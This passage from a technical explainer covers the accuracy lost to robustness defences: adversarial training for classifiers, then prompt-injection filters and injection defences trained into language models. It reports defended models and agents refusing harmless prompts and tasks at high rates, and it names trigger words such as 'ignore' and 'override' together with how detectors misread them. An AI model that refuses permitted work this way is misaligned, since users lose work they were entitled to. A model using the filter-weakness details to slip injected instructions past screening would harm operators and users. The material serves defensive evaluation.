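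Raghunathan and colleagues show the same effect with three features and a linear rule. The learner is trained on one example, (0, 0, 1), and chooses the weights with the smallest sum of squares that fit it. It learns the third weight correctly and sets the other two to zero. Suppose the true values of those two weights are 1 and 0, and their features have mean zero and variances of 1 and 9. The average squared error is then 1, all of it from the first feature.

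Now add the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct value, 1. The smallest weights that fit it are ½ and ½. The error from the first feature falls to ¼, but the second feature, which should have no weight, adds 9 × ¼, for a total of 2.5. In general, if the first two features have true weights θ₁ and θ₂ and variances *v*₁ and *v*₂, the extra example increases the error when

$$v_2(\theta_1-3\theta_2)>v_1(3\theta_1-\theta_2)$$

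In the example, this means the second feature's variance is more than three times the first's. If the variances were equal, the extra example would halve the error. Another example that distinguished the two features would remove the error.

### Robust self-training

Collecting more labels is the obvious remedy, but unlabelled inputs can also help. In robust self-training, the designer trains an ordinary model on the labelled data, uses it to predict labels for the unlabelled inputs, and then trains a robust model on both sets. This keeps the robust model's predictions on clean inputs close to the ordinary model's while it learns to withstand perturbations.

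In the three-feature example, the second feature varies much more than the first across the unlabelled inputs. Among the weights that fit both labelled examples, robust self-training chooses those whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary model's. These weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the error falls to 0.1, below the ordinary model's error of 1. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for linear regression without noise, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than ordinary training, and that its robust error never exceeds its clean error.

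They also tested the method on CIFAR-10 with unlabelled pictures from Tiny Images, a large collection of small photographs. It improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training at every size of the labelled set. The gains were largest when labels were scarce, which is also when adversarial training did the most damage. They found similar gains for rotated and shifted images.

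These experiments show that extra data recover some of the lost accuracy. It is less certain that enough data would recover all of it. The CIFAR-100 network in the table at the start of this section was trained with synthetic images and still trailed the undefended network by 16.2 points.

To test for a shortage of data, a designer can train both kinds of network on a quarter, half and all of the available examples. If the clean accuracy gap narrows steadily, more data will probably narrow it further. The spline example suggests another sign, which is that the new mistakes concentrate among rare kinds of input. Before relying on self-training, the designer should check that the unlabelled inputs are unmanipulated and come from the same population. The ordinary model's mistakes on them become training labels for the robust one. (With very few examples, adversarial training can even increase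 error under attack, as Clarysse and colleagues found.)

### Perturbations that change the true label

The human classifier in Raghunathan and colleagues' argument is robust only if the perturbations leave the image recognisable. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a perturbation radius of 0.5 lets an adversary turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier gives that grey image only one label, so in a balanced set of ten classes it can be robust on at most one image in ten, however it was trained. A classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same label reaches that limit.

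Smaller radii can cause a milder form of the same problem. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes to images that led human labellers to assign them a different class. Robust classifiers still gave the original label, and some had been mathematically proven to do so. Standard robust error treats the unchanged label as correct. Tramèr and colleagues found that defences against ordinary perturbations made classifiers worse at detecting such changes.

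*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) reports similar behaviour in networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. An adversary here adds or removes links, and people can't easily see whether a node still belongs to its old class, so the researchers used artificial graphs for which they could calculate the correct class. For most nodes, the usual sets of permitted changes included many that altered the correct class. All the networks they examined were "over-robust", meaning they kept their old answer after the correct one had changed. Using the known labels of neighbouring nodes when making predictions reduced this problem and improved accuracy.

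*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for photographs at the usual radius. The researchers trained CIFAR-10 networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a curve to their accuracy under attack. Their best network reached about 74%, and the curve levels off near 90%. In a small study, they estimated that people would also reach only about 90% on attacked images, because some of the images no longer show the original class. If that estimate is right, adversarial training at this radius trains networks on some wrong labels, and people are less robust classifiers than Raghunathan and colleagues assume.

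A designer can check for this cause by showing perturbed images to people who don't know the original labels. If they assign a different class to 20 of 200 images, the estimated share of images whose class changed is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 14%. The sample should include images on which the defended network kept its old answer, since robust error wrongly counts that answer as correct if the class has changed. The remedy is to reduce the radius or exclude changes that alter the label.

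This cause differs from class overlap, where a perturbed input looks like another class but keeps its true label. Spam with harmless-looking words added is still spam, so a filter that keeps blocking it is correct, even if it also blocks some legitimate messages.

### Wider margins than the radius requires

Adversarial training only has to keep the boundary one perturbation radius away from each image, but it may push the boundary further, into regions that belong to another class. *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off* (Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2022) identifies this as a cause of lost clean accuracy.

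Their remedy is to add "helper examples" to the training set. If the attack moves an image *x* to *x* + δ, the helper example lies twice as far out, at *x* + 2δ. Its label is the class that an ordinarily trained network predicts for *x* + δ, which is usually not the original class. The robust network must still predict the original class at *x* + δ but can switch to another by *x* + 2δ, which discourages a margin much wider than the attack radius.

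Other methods give each training image its own radius. One of them, MMA training (2020), aims to directly maximise each image's distance from the boundary. Images near the boundary then receive smaller perturbations than they would with a fixed radius.

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues experimented with such images, classing an image as a boundary example if the network labelled it correctly but a perturbation of a tenth of the usual radius could change the label. When they reduced the training perturbations of these images to a tenth of the radius or to zero, accuracy under attack hardly changed, and the reduction to a tenth also improved clean accuracy. When they reduced the perturbations of all the other images instead, accuracy under attack fell considerably. The network apparently gains little protection from full-strength perturbations of images it can barely classify.

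The table gives scores that Wang and colleagues report for a small network on CIFAR-100. The method makes fewer mistakes than plain adversarial training when the share of inputs that are attacked is below the figure in the last column, which is calculated from these scores.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Better if fewer are attacked than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 56.6% | 25.0% | – |
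| Helper examples | 59.2% | 23.8% | 67% |
| MMA training | 60.6% | 18.4% | 38% |
| *Robust Alignment* | 58.5% | 25.7% | always better |

The scores come from several papers, so differences of a point or less may reflect different training settings. MMA training regains the most clean accuracy but loses much more protection than the helper examples do. The method in *Robust Alignment* improves both scores. It uses weaker perturbations near the boundary and also makes the network's answers vary smoothly between perturbed versions of an image, but the scores alone don't show how much each change contributes. With a larger network, the clean accuracy gain disappears on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

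Some researchers have done the opposite and given images near the boundary more weight. Two such methods, GAIRAT and MAIL, reach 78.7% and 79.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and less than 40% under attack. Adversarial training with weight averaging is at least four points better on both measures. This supports putting less emphasis on images near the boundary, although the methods also differ in other ways.

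To detect excess margin, a designer can attack the network at radii larger than the one used in training. If the network was trained for a radius of 8 and most of its correct answers stay correct at 16, the margin is probably wider than necessary. Weak attacks would also leave most answers correct, so the designer should confirm the result with several different attacks.

### One network with two objectives

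A single network may also lose accuracy because training for clean images and training for perturbed ones require different changes to its parameters. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this conflict by comparing the gradient of the loss on clean images with the gradient of the loss on perturbed images. A gradient gives the direction and rate at which a loss changes with the parameters. The measure multiplies the two gradients' lengths together, then multiplies the result by 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. It is zero when the gradients point the same way.

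They report conflict in several networks and data sets, and that it increases with the radius. They also prove an upper limit on the conflict that grows with the square of the radius, but a rising limit doesn't by itself mean that the conflict rises. The measure also depends on the length of the gradients, so it can be high because training is far from finished or because the objectives are opposed.

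The remedy compares the clean and adversarial gradients at each training step. If the angle between them exceeds a chosen limit, the method adds enough of the clean gradient to the adversarial one to bring the angle down to that limit. Otherwise, it uses the clean gradient alone. For a small network, clean accuracy rose from 82.4% to 86.6%. The reported robustness is harder to believe. Under one attack, accuracy falls only from 74.4% to 70.3% when the radius increases from 8 to 32, which suggests that the attack was failing. A stronger attack lowers these figures to 63.0% and 44.6%.

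### Mixing an accurate and a robust network

Instead of reconciling the objectives in one network, a designer can keep two networks and combine their answers. Bai and colleagues give class *i* the probability

$$(1-\alpha)\,g_i(x)+\alpha\,h_i(x),\qquad \tfrac12\le\alpha\le1$$

where *g* is an undefended network and *h* a robust one. They set *g* to 1 for the class that the undefended network prefers and 0 for all others, so its confidence doesn't matter. The robust network's answer is then certain to win if its probability exceeds that of every other class by at least (1 − α)/α.

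Suppose α is 0.8, which makes this threshold 0.25, and the undefended network predicts "dog". If the robust network gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.2, the mixed probabilities are 0.48 and 0.36, so the mixture predicts "cat". If the robust network gives "cat" 0.4 and "dog" 0.3, the mixed probabilities are 0.32 and 0.44, so the mixture predicts "dog". The mixture follows the robust network when that network is confident, and otherwise follows the undefended one.

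This works because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Bai and colleagues found that they are more confident even in correct answers on attacked images than in wrong answers on clean ones. The undefended network can therefore correct many of the robust network's low-confidence mistakes on clean images, while the robust network's confident answers usually outweigh the undefended network's under attack.

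MixedNUTS strengthens this difference by transforming the robust network's scores before mixing, which shrinks small gaps between the leading classes and enlarges large ones. A search chooses the transformation's three parameters together with α, and neither network needs retraining. The search minimises the robust network's confident mistakes on clean images while keeping a chosen share of its correct answers under attack (98.5% for the two CIFAR sets and 99% for ImageNet).

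The last column of the results table, calculated from the accuracies, gives the range within which the share of attacked inputs must fall for the mixture to make fewer mistakes than either network alone.

| Data set | Clean, robust network | Clean, mixture | Attacked, robust network | Attacked, mixture | Mixture is best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% | 95.2% | 71.1% | 69.7% | 5% to 59% |
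| CIFAR-100 | 75.2% | 83.1% | 42.7% | 41.8% | 17% to 90% |
| ImageNet | 78.9% | 81.5% | 59.6% | 58.5% | 7% to 71% |

The mixture recovers about half of the clean accuracy gap on CIFAR-100 and a little over a third on the other two datasets. It does so over a wide range of attack rates, so it suits a designer who doesn't know how many inputs attackers will perturb.

Setting *g* to 0 or 1 removes the gradient that many attacks follow, which can make a classifier look more robust than it is. Bai and colleagues therefore tested the mixture with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence, and gave the attack a smooth substitute for the mixture. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 42.97% under a less thorough version of the attack and 41.80% under the full version. An attack that needs no gradients found no further errors after the full version, which is good evidence that the gradients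 were no longer misleading.

Each input has to pass through both networks, so the mixture needs more computation than the robust network alone. The increase is about 25% on CIFAR-10, while on ImageNet the computation roughly doubles.

Mixing networks can also replace choosing β in TRADES. In a test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Bai and colleagues mixed an ordinary network with one trained at a β of 6. The mixtures had a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than networks trained at intermediate values of β. A designer can also adjust a mixture after deployment, whereas changing β requires training a new network.

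### Extra classes for perturbed images

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, train a single network with two versions of each class. The training label for a clean photograph of a cat puts most of its weight on "cat" and the rest on a second, "dummy" cat class. For a perturbed photograph, most of the weight goes on the dummy class. In use, the system converts a dummy class back to the original. When the researchers instead treated the two versions as entirely separate classes, the network did well against the attack used in training, but its accuracy collapsed under AutoAttack.

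The idea came from a comparison of four adversarial training methods. For more than 80% of test images, either all four resisted the attack or all four failed, and all four misclassified up to 40% of attacked images. Wang and colleagues conclude that requiring the same class for an image and its perturbed version is too strict. But the four networks had the same architecture and training data, so the shared failures could also come from too few examples, overlapping classes or changed labels.

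Under AutoAttack, the extra classes appeared to improve both kinds of accuracy considerably. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) then tested three of the four defences with an adaptive attack that accounts for the extra classes. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results. MART and Cons-AT are variants of adversarial training.

| Method | Clean, before | Clean, with extra classes | AutoAttack, before | AutoAttack, with extra classes | Adaptive attack, with extra classes |
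|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 82.9% | 88.8% | 46.7% | 58.6% | 29.5% |
| MART | 77.9% | 80.7% | 46.7% | 50.2% | 39.8% |
| Cons-AT | 83.4% | 89.5% | 47.7% | 57.2% | 31.3% |
| TRADES | 79.7% | 77.7% | 47.6% | 48.2% | – |

The clean accuracy gains are real, but for the three retested defences they come with a loss of protection. With plain adversarial training, the extra classes raise accuracy by 5.9 points on clean images and lower it by 17.2 points under attack. The network with extra classes is therefore the better choice only if attackers perturb fewer than about a quarter of inputs. An attack tailored to the original networks might lower their scores somewhat too, which would raise that threshold. With TRADES, the extra classes lowered clean accuracy and hardly helped even under AutoAttack.

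On CIFAR-100, adding extra classes to plain adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 56.6% to 70.7%, while accuracy under AutoAttack stayed almost the same, at about 25%. The adaptive attack reduced the accuracy of the model with extra classes to 10.6%. A designer who relied on AutoAttack would have concluded that the extra classes added 14 points of clean accuracy without reducing robustness.

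### Choosing which test to run first

A designer should start with the tests that require no training. Showing perturbed images to people takes a few hours, and attacking the existing network at larger radii takes only computation. If an undefended network is available, mixing it with the defended one is also quick. Training at several radii or with several amounts of data takes longest. A classifier can have more than one of these problems, so the designer should remeasure clean accuracy and accuracy under adaptive attack after each change.

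These tests are for defences against worst-case perturbations. If the inputs come from people who respond to a rule, the designer should first run a pilot to check the assumptions about their behaviour.

| Sign | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss grows with the radius and persists as data increase | Classes overlap at this radius | Train at several radii and data sizes | Use a smaller radius, or choose β for the expected share of attacks |
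| The loss shrinks as data increase, and new mistakes concentrate among rare inputs | Too few examples | Train on a quarter, half and all of the data | Collect more data, or use robust self-training |
| People give perturbed inputs a different label | The radius includes changes to the true label | Have people label perturbed inputs without seeing the original labels | Use a smaller radius, or exclude changes that alter the label |
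| Correct answers survive far beyond the training radius | Margins are too wide | Attack at larger radii with several strong attacks | Add helper examples, or weaken perturbations near the boundary |
| An undefended network corrects many of the defended network's hesitant mistakes | One network serves two objectives | Mix the two networks and test the mixture with an adaptive attack | Use the mixture |

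## Filters that screen prompts to language models

Most prompt-injection detectors give each message a score from 0 to 1 before the language model reads it, and block any message that scores above a cut-off, often 0.5. Developers train these detectors on known attacks and ordinary requests.

If the attacks in a detector's training data often contain "ignore" or "override" and the ordinary requests rarely do, the detector can lower its training error by treating those words as evidence of an attack. In an example from *InjecGuard*, a user asks whether they can ignore a warning in their code. The open-source detector ProtectAIv2 gives "ignore" far more weight than the rest of the sentence and classifies the question as an attack.

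### How this differs from a moved threshold

Like the lender with a threshold of 640, the detector rejects some people who did nothing to influence its answer, because others might. Without a filter, every harmless prompt would get through, so each one the detector flags reduces accuracy on clean inputs. Lowering the cut-off catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless prompts.

The lender's scores rank applicants sensibly, since people with higher scores are more likely to repay, but a detector that has learned to react to single words ranks some harmless prompts above real attacks. Suppose it gives the harmless question about the warning a score of 0.95 and an attack without any suspicious words 0.90. Every cut-off that lets the question through also lets the attack through, so the developer has to change what the detector has learned, usually by retraining it.

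### The NotInject test set

To measure this fault, the *InjecGuard* researchers built NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary requests, and looked for those that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model removed irrelevant candidates, and three people with security expertise rated the rest, which left 113 trigger words. The language model then wrote 113 harmless prompts with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. The researchers checked every prompt by hand.

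The table converts the paper's accuracies into error rates. The ordinary harmless prompts and the attacks come from other public test sets. GPT-4o is a general language model that the researchers asked to judge each prompt, and LlamaGuard3 is a filter for harmful content of all kinds.

| Filter | Wrong flags, NotInject | Wrong flags, ordinary prompts | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
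| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 65.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

The first three filters also block about two thirds or more of ordinary prompts, so trigger words explain only part of their errors. The effect of trigger words is clearer for ProtectAIv2, whose wrong flags triple on NotInject. The paper compares ProtectAIv2's accuracy of 57% with the 50% expected from random guessing, but this is a poor baseline because NotInject contains no attacks, so a filter that never flags anything would score 100%. LlamaGuard3 scores close to 100% but misses 72% of attacks.

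More trigger words usually mean more wrong flags. ProtectAIv2 wrongly flagged 24% of the prompts with one trigger word, 52% of those with two and 54% of those with three. But the topics also change. Technical questions make up 16 of the 113 prompts with one trigger word and 41 of those with three, so the extra trigger words may not account for the whole increase.

*Safety Reconstructed* also used NotInject to test filters that look for harmful content in general. Granite's increase from 1.8% to 10.6%, mentioned in the first section, was from 2 to 12 wrong flags, each out of 113 prompts. Qwen3Guard's wrong flags rose from none to four, while ShieldGemma and LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the 339 prompts. With samples this small, Granite's true rate for three trigger words could be from about 6% to 18%, and a filter with no wrong flags could still have a true rate of about 1%.

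Most of these filters predict a verdict directly. LLaDA-Guard instead compares how well the whole text fits the labels "safe" and "unsafe", which its developers believe keeps the verdict from depending on single words. Its NotInject result is weak support for that explanation, because ShieldGemma predicts a verdict directly and also flagged nothing. LLaDA-Guard did flag 12% of the prompts in PHTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito. A filter that flags nothing on NotInject may therefore still wrongly flag prompts because of other words, and NotInject doesn't measure how many injections a filter catches.

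### Retraining on harmless sentences

*InjecGuard* describes a filter of the same name, first trained on about 60,000 harmless prompts and 15,000 attacks. Adding 435 attacks in formats that were rare in the data raised the share of attacks caught from 70.2% to 76.0% and lowered the share of ordinary prompts wrongly flagged from 21.5% to 18.6%. On NotInject, however, wrong flags rose from 24.8% to 35.7%. Testing only on attacks and ordinary prompts would have missed this increase.

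To correct the fault, the researchers fed the filter every entry in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't be an attack, so the filter had wrongly learned to treat any word it flagged as evidence of one. A language model wrote 1,000 harmless sentences containing one to three of these words, and the researchers retrained the filter from scratch with these sentences added to its training data. Wrong flags on NotInject fell to 12.7%, and the share of attacks caught rose slightly, to 77.4%. Continuing to train the existing filter on the new sentences instead left wrong flags at 31.9%.

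Changing the number of added sentences trades one kind of error for the other, much as moving a cut-off does. With 500 sentences, the filter wrongly flagged 25.4% of NotInject prompts and caught 80.6% of attacks. With 2,000, it wrongly flagged 7.4% and caught 71.1%. A developer can choose the number by weighing false alarms against missed attacks.

NotInject probably overstates the improvement, because the same language model, following the same instructions, produced both its test prompts and the new training sentences. On a separate set of difficult harmless prompts, retraining reduced the share wrongly flagged only from 12.1% to 8.9%.

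### Harmless prompts from public collections

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested whether this kind of retraining also helps with prompts from other sources. They assembled 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks. They wrote 600 for the test and selected the other 872 from public collections of conversations and instructions, choosing prompts about security, system prompts or similar topics. In a check of 200 prompts, three were not clearly harmless, so labelling mistakes can explain only a small part of the error rates.

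Three detectors were trained on 27,093 prompts, about half of them attacks. One is a linear model that adds up word weights, and the other two, DistilBERT and DeBERTa, are neural networks. The table gives the rate of wrong flags at a cut-off of 0.5, except in the last column, which gives the lowest rate on the public prompts at any cut-off that keeps F1 on the ordinary test set at 0.95 or more.

| Detector | Ordinary prompts | Public prompts | Prompts written for the test | Public prompts, best cut-off |
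|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% | 24.1% |
| DistilBERT | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% | 27.7% |
| DeBERTa | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% | 22.6% |

DeBERTa has an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test data but blocks nearly a third of the public prompts. No cut-off reduces that share to 10% for any of the three detectors while keeping the required F1. In one training run, DeBERTa gave 32% of all the difficult prompts a score of at least 0.9 and 63% a score of at most 0.1. Because few scores lie in between, small changes to the cut-off make little difference.

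Shire and Kim then added 419 harmless prompts with security-related language to the training data. DeBERTa's rate of wrong flags fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the prompts written for the test, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public ones. DistilBERT's rate fell from 48.4% to 1.2% on the test's own prompts and from 46.1% to 39.0% on the public ones. Varying the number of added prompts between 100 and 419 made no clear difference to the results on the public prompts. These results show that a developer shouldn't judge a retrained filter on prompts made the same way as the new training data. All the added prompts resembled those written for the test, so the experiment doesn't show what retraining on real users' prompts would achieve.

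Phrasing, as well as single words, can cause filters to wrongly flag prompts. DeBERTa flagged 59% of the public prompts that assigned the language model a role, set up a fictional scene or told it to run something, compared with 25% of the others. In a separate test, the linear model flagged about 25% of harmless legal texts but no medical ones.

### Inside a linear detector

The linear model's learned weights can be inspected directly. The model multiplies each word's weight by a measure of the word's prominence in the prompt and adds the results. The sum is the logarithm of the odds of an attack, which the model converts into a probability. A word with a weight of 5 and a prominence of 0.3 adds 1.5 to the sum, which multiplies the odds by about 4.5, whatever the rest of the sentence means.

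Shire and Kim found weights between about 4 and 6 for words such as "disregard", "instructions", "system", "tool" and "hidden". Terms associated with overriding instructions appear in 23% of the harmless public prompts, and references to systems, tools or context appear in 39%. The detector gave an 85% probability of being an attack to a harmless prompt that asks for help writing a system prompt that resists attempts to change the model's role.

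Shire and Kim's crude list of forbidden phrases caught only 3.5% of attacks in the ordinary test set but flagged 23% of the difficult harmless prompts, which shows how often those prompts contain suspicious vocabulary. The neural networks make similar mistakes. Shire and Kim hypothesise that suspicious vocabulary triggers these too, but they did not examine the networks' internal workings.

### Defences trained into the language model

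Developers can also train the language model itself to reject injected instructions, using labelled examples of attacks and harmless prompts. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested two such methods, StruQ and SecAlign, on versions of Llama 3 and Mistral. They identified three biases, related to a request's position, words and topic.

Researchers tested for position bias by putting two harmless exam questions in one prompt. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama 3 with StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, and its accuracy was 60% on the first and 5% on the second. Mistral with SecAlign refused 1% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Injected instructions often come after the legitimate ones, so the models apparently learned to reject whatever comes later. The user wanted both answers here, but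 ignoring the second question would be correct in an application where only the first part of a prompt may give instructions.

To test the word bias, the researchers inserted a single word common in attacks into harmless prompts. Wrong refusals increased by up to 50%, while a neutral technical word of similar length had no such effect. To test the topic bias, they used harmless tasks on subjects missing from the defence's training data, and accuracy dropped by up to 40%. Both figures are maximums, so the typical effect may be much smaller.

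Refusals can do more damage when a model works as an agent, carrying out multi-step tasks with tools such as email or a calendar. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, gave 97 harmless tasks to defended and undefended agents and examined the first step, before the agents had read any outside text. Undefended Llama 3 produced a valid action in 97% of tasks. With SecAlign the figure was 53%, and nearly all the failures were refusals. With StruQ it was 23%, and most of the failures were commands that the software couldn't read. Those unreadable commands reflect a loss of ability rather than excessive suspicion, and a filter in front of an unchanged model would not cause them.

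An agent can sometimes complete a task even if its first step fails. Llama 3 with StruQ completed 80% of tasks, compared with 87% without a defence, so it must have completed many of them by retrying after a failed first step. Mistral with SecAlign completed only 1%, compared with 50% for undefended Mistral. These rates also cover later steps, in which the researchers added attack-like phrases to some of the tools' output. "Completed" may mean only that the agent stopped before the ten-step limit, because the reported shares of completed and timed-out tasks always add up to 100%.

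Meta SecAlign, a defence for Llama 3.1, did far less harm. The defended model produced a valid first action in 95% of tasks and completed 86%, so training a model against injection doesn't have to make it unable to work as an agent.

Li and Zhao also measured how often models wrongly refused 61 harmless pieces of technical documentation that use words such as "bypass" and "override". Undefended Llama 3 refused none. With StruQ it refused 43 (70.5%, 95% interval about 58% to 80%), and with SecAlign it refused 15 (24.6%, 95% interval about 16% to 37%). Mistral with SecAlign refused 36.1%. The paper also reports rates of 54.5% for Mistral with StruQ, 0.6% for undefended Llama 3.1 and 0.2% for Meta SecAlign. None of these three rates can be a share of 61, so they must come from other samples or contain errors.

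The way the researchers chose the 61 samples may have raised the rates. Their design defines one category as prompts that the undefended model answers and the defended one refuses. If they selected samples because they behaved this way, the results show that such refusals exist but exaggerate how common they are. Li and Zhao report wrong refusal rates below 5% for the same kinds of defence on the usual single-exchange tests.

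### What a stricter filter costs when attacks are rare

The number of users a filter will block depends on the mix of prompts the service receives, so an operator can't predict it from error rates on difficult prompts alone. For example, a service might receive a million prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks. A lenient filter might catch 80% of the attacks and wrongly flag 0.5% of the harmless prompts, while a strict one might catch 95% and wrongly flag 2.5%.

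| Filter | Attacks stopped | Harmless prompts blocked | Extra harmless prompts blocked per extra attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – |
| Lenient | 800 | 4,995 | 6 |
| Strict | 950 | 24,975 | 133 |

The strict filter stops 150 more attacks and blocks about 20,000 more harmless prompts, or 133 for each additional attack. Its average over all the attacks it stops is only 26, which makes the last step look much cheaper than it is. If π is the share of prompts that are attacks, the number in the last column is

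$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{\text{increase in the wrong-flag rate}}{\text{increase in the detection rate}}$$

The stricter filter is worth having if the average missed attack does more than 133 times as much harm as a blocked harmless prompt. If a blocked prompt costs the operator two dollars in lost business and support, the average missed attack must cost more than about 266 dollars. This average includes attacks that get past the filter but fail because the language model ignores them. If only one in ten succeeds, each success must do more than 1,330 times the harm of a blocked prompt.

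Plain accuracy is useless for this decision because it is highest with no filter. Having no filter produces 1,000 errors, all missed attacks, while the lenient filter makes 5,195 errors and the strict one 25,025. A filter makes sense here only because missing an attack is worse than flagging a harmless prompt.

The result also depends heavily on how common attacks are. If 1% of prompts are attacks, the strict filter blocks 13 extra harmless prompts for each extra attack it stops. If one prompt in 100,000 is an attack, it blocks about 13,300. Shire and Kim calculate that, with one attack per thousand prompts, only 7% of the prompts DeBERTa flags would be real attacks, despite its high F1.

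The rate of wrong flags also depends on what users ask about. DeBERTa wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary prompts and 31.4% of the public security-related ones. If 4% of a service's harmless prompts were like the security-related ones, the overall rate would be about 2.4%, and a few users would receive most of the wrong flags. A service for programmers could have a much higher rate than one for recipes.

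An operator can't simply adopt a developer's published figure. Shire and Kim point out that the published results for two widely available detectors, including ProtectAIv2, come from private test sets that outsiders can't check. It is safer to log the filter's decisions for a while without blocking anything, then have people label a sample of the flagged prompts. To compare two filters, the operator can label the prompts on which they disagree.

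### The case for a strict filter

Some operators have good reason to accept 133 blocked prompts for each additional attack stopped. An assistant that can transfer money or read confidential files could cause a large loss with a single wrong action, while most users can rephrase a blocked request in a minute. Attackers can also retry, and if each attempt has an independent 80% chance of detection, an attacker who makes five attempts has a 67% chance of getting at least one through. At 95% detection, the chance is 23%. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures and reuse what works, but a stricter filter still gives the operator more time to notice the attacker and close the account.

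Repeated screening also interrupts honest users more often. If the filter screens each of ten steps in an agent's task and its errors are independent, wrongly flagging 0.5% of harmless steps interrupts about 5% of harmless tasks, and wrongly flagging 2.5% interrupts about 22%. An operator might therefore use the strict cut-off for steps that can do serious damage, such as a payment, and the lenient one for the rest.

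Flagged prompts can go to a second check instead of being blocked immediately. The strict filter flags 25,925 of the million prompts, few enough for the second check to be slower. Suppose this check releases 90% of the harmless prompts and mistakenly releases 5% of the attacks. Together, the two would stop about 900 attacks and block about 2,500 harmless prompts, better on both counts than the lenient filter alone. In the *InjecGuard* tests, GPT-4o took about eight seconds per prompt and the small filter about 15 milliseconds, so a check like GPT-4o is practical only for flagged prompts. The second check also has to make different mistakes from the first filter. If both treat "ignore" as evidence of an attack, the second will repeat many of the first one's false alarms.
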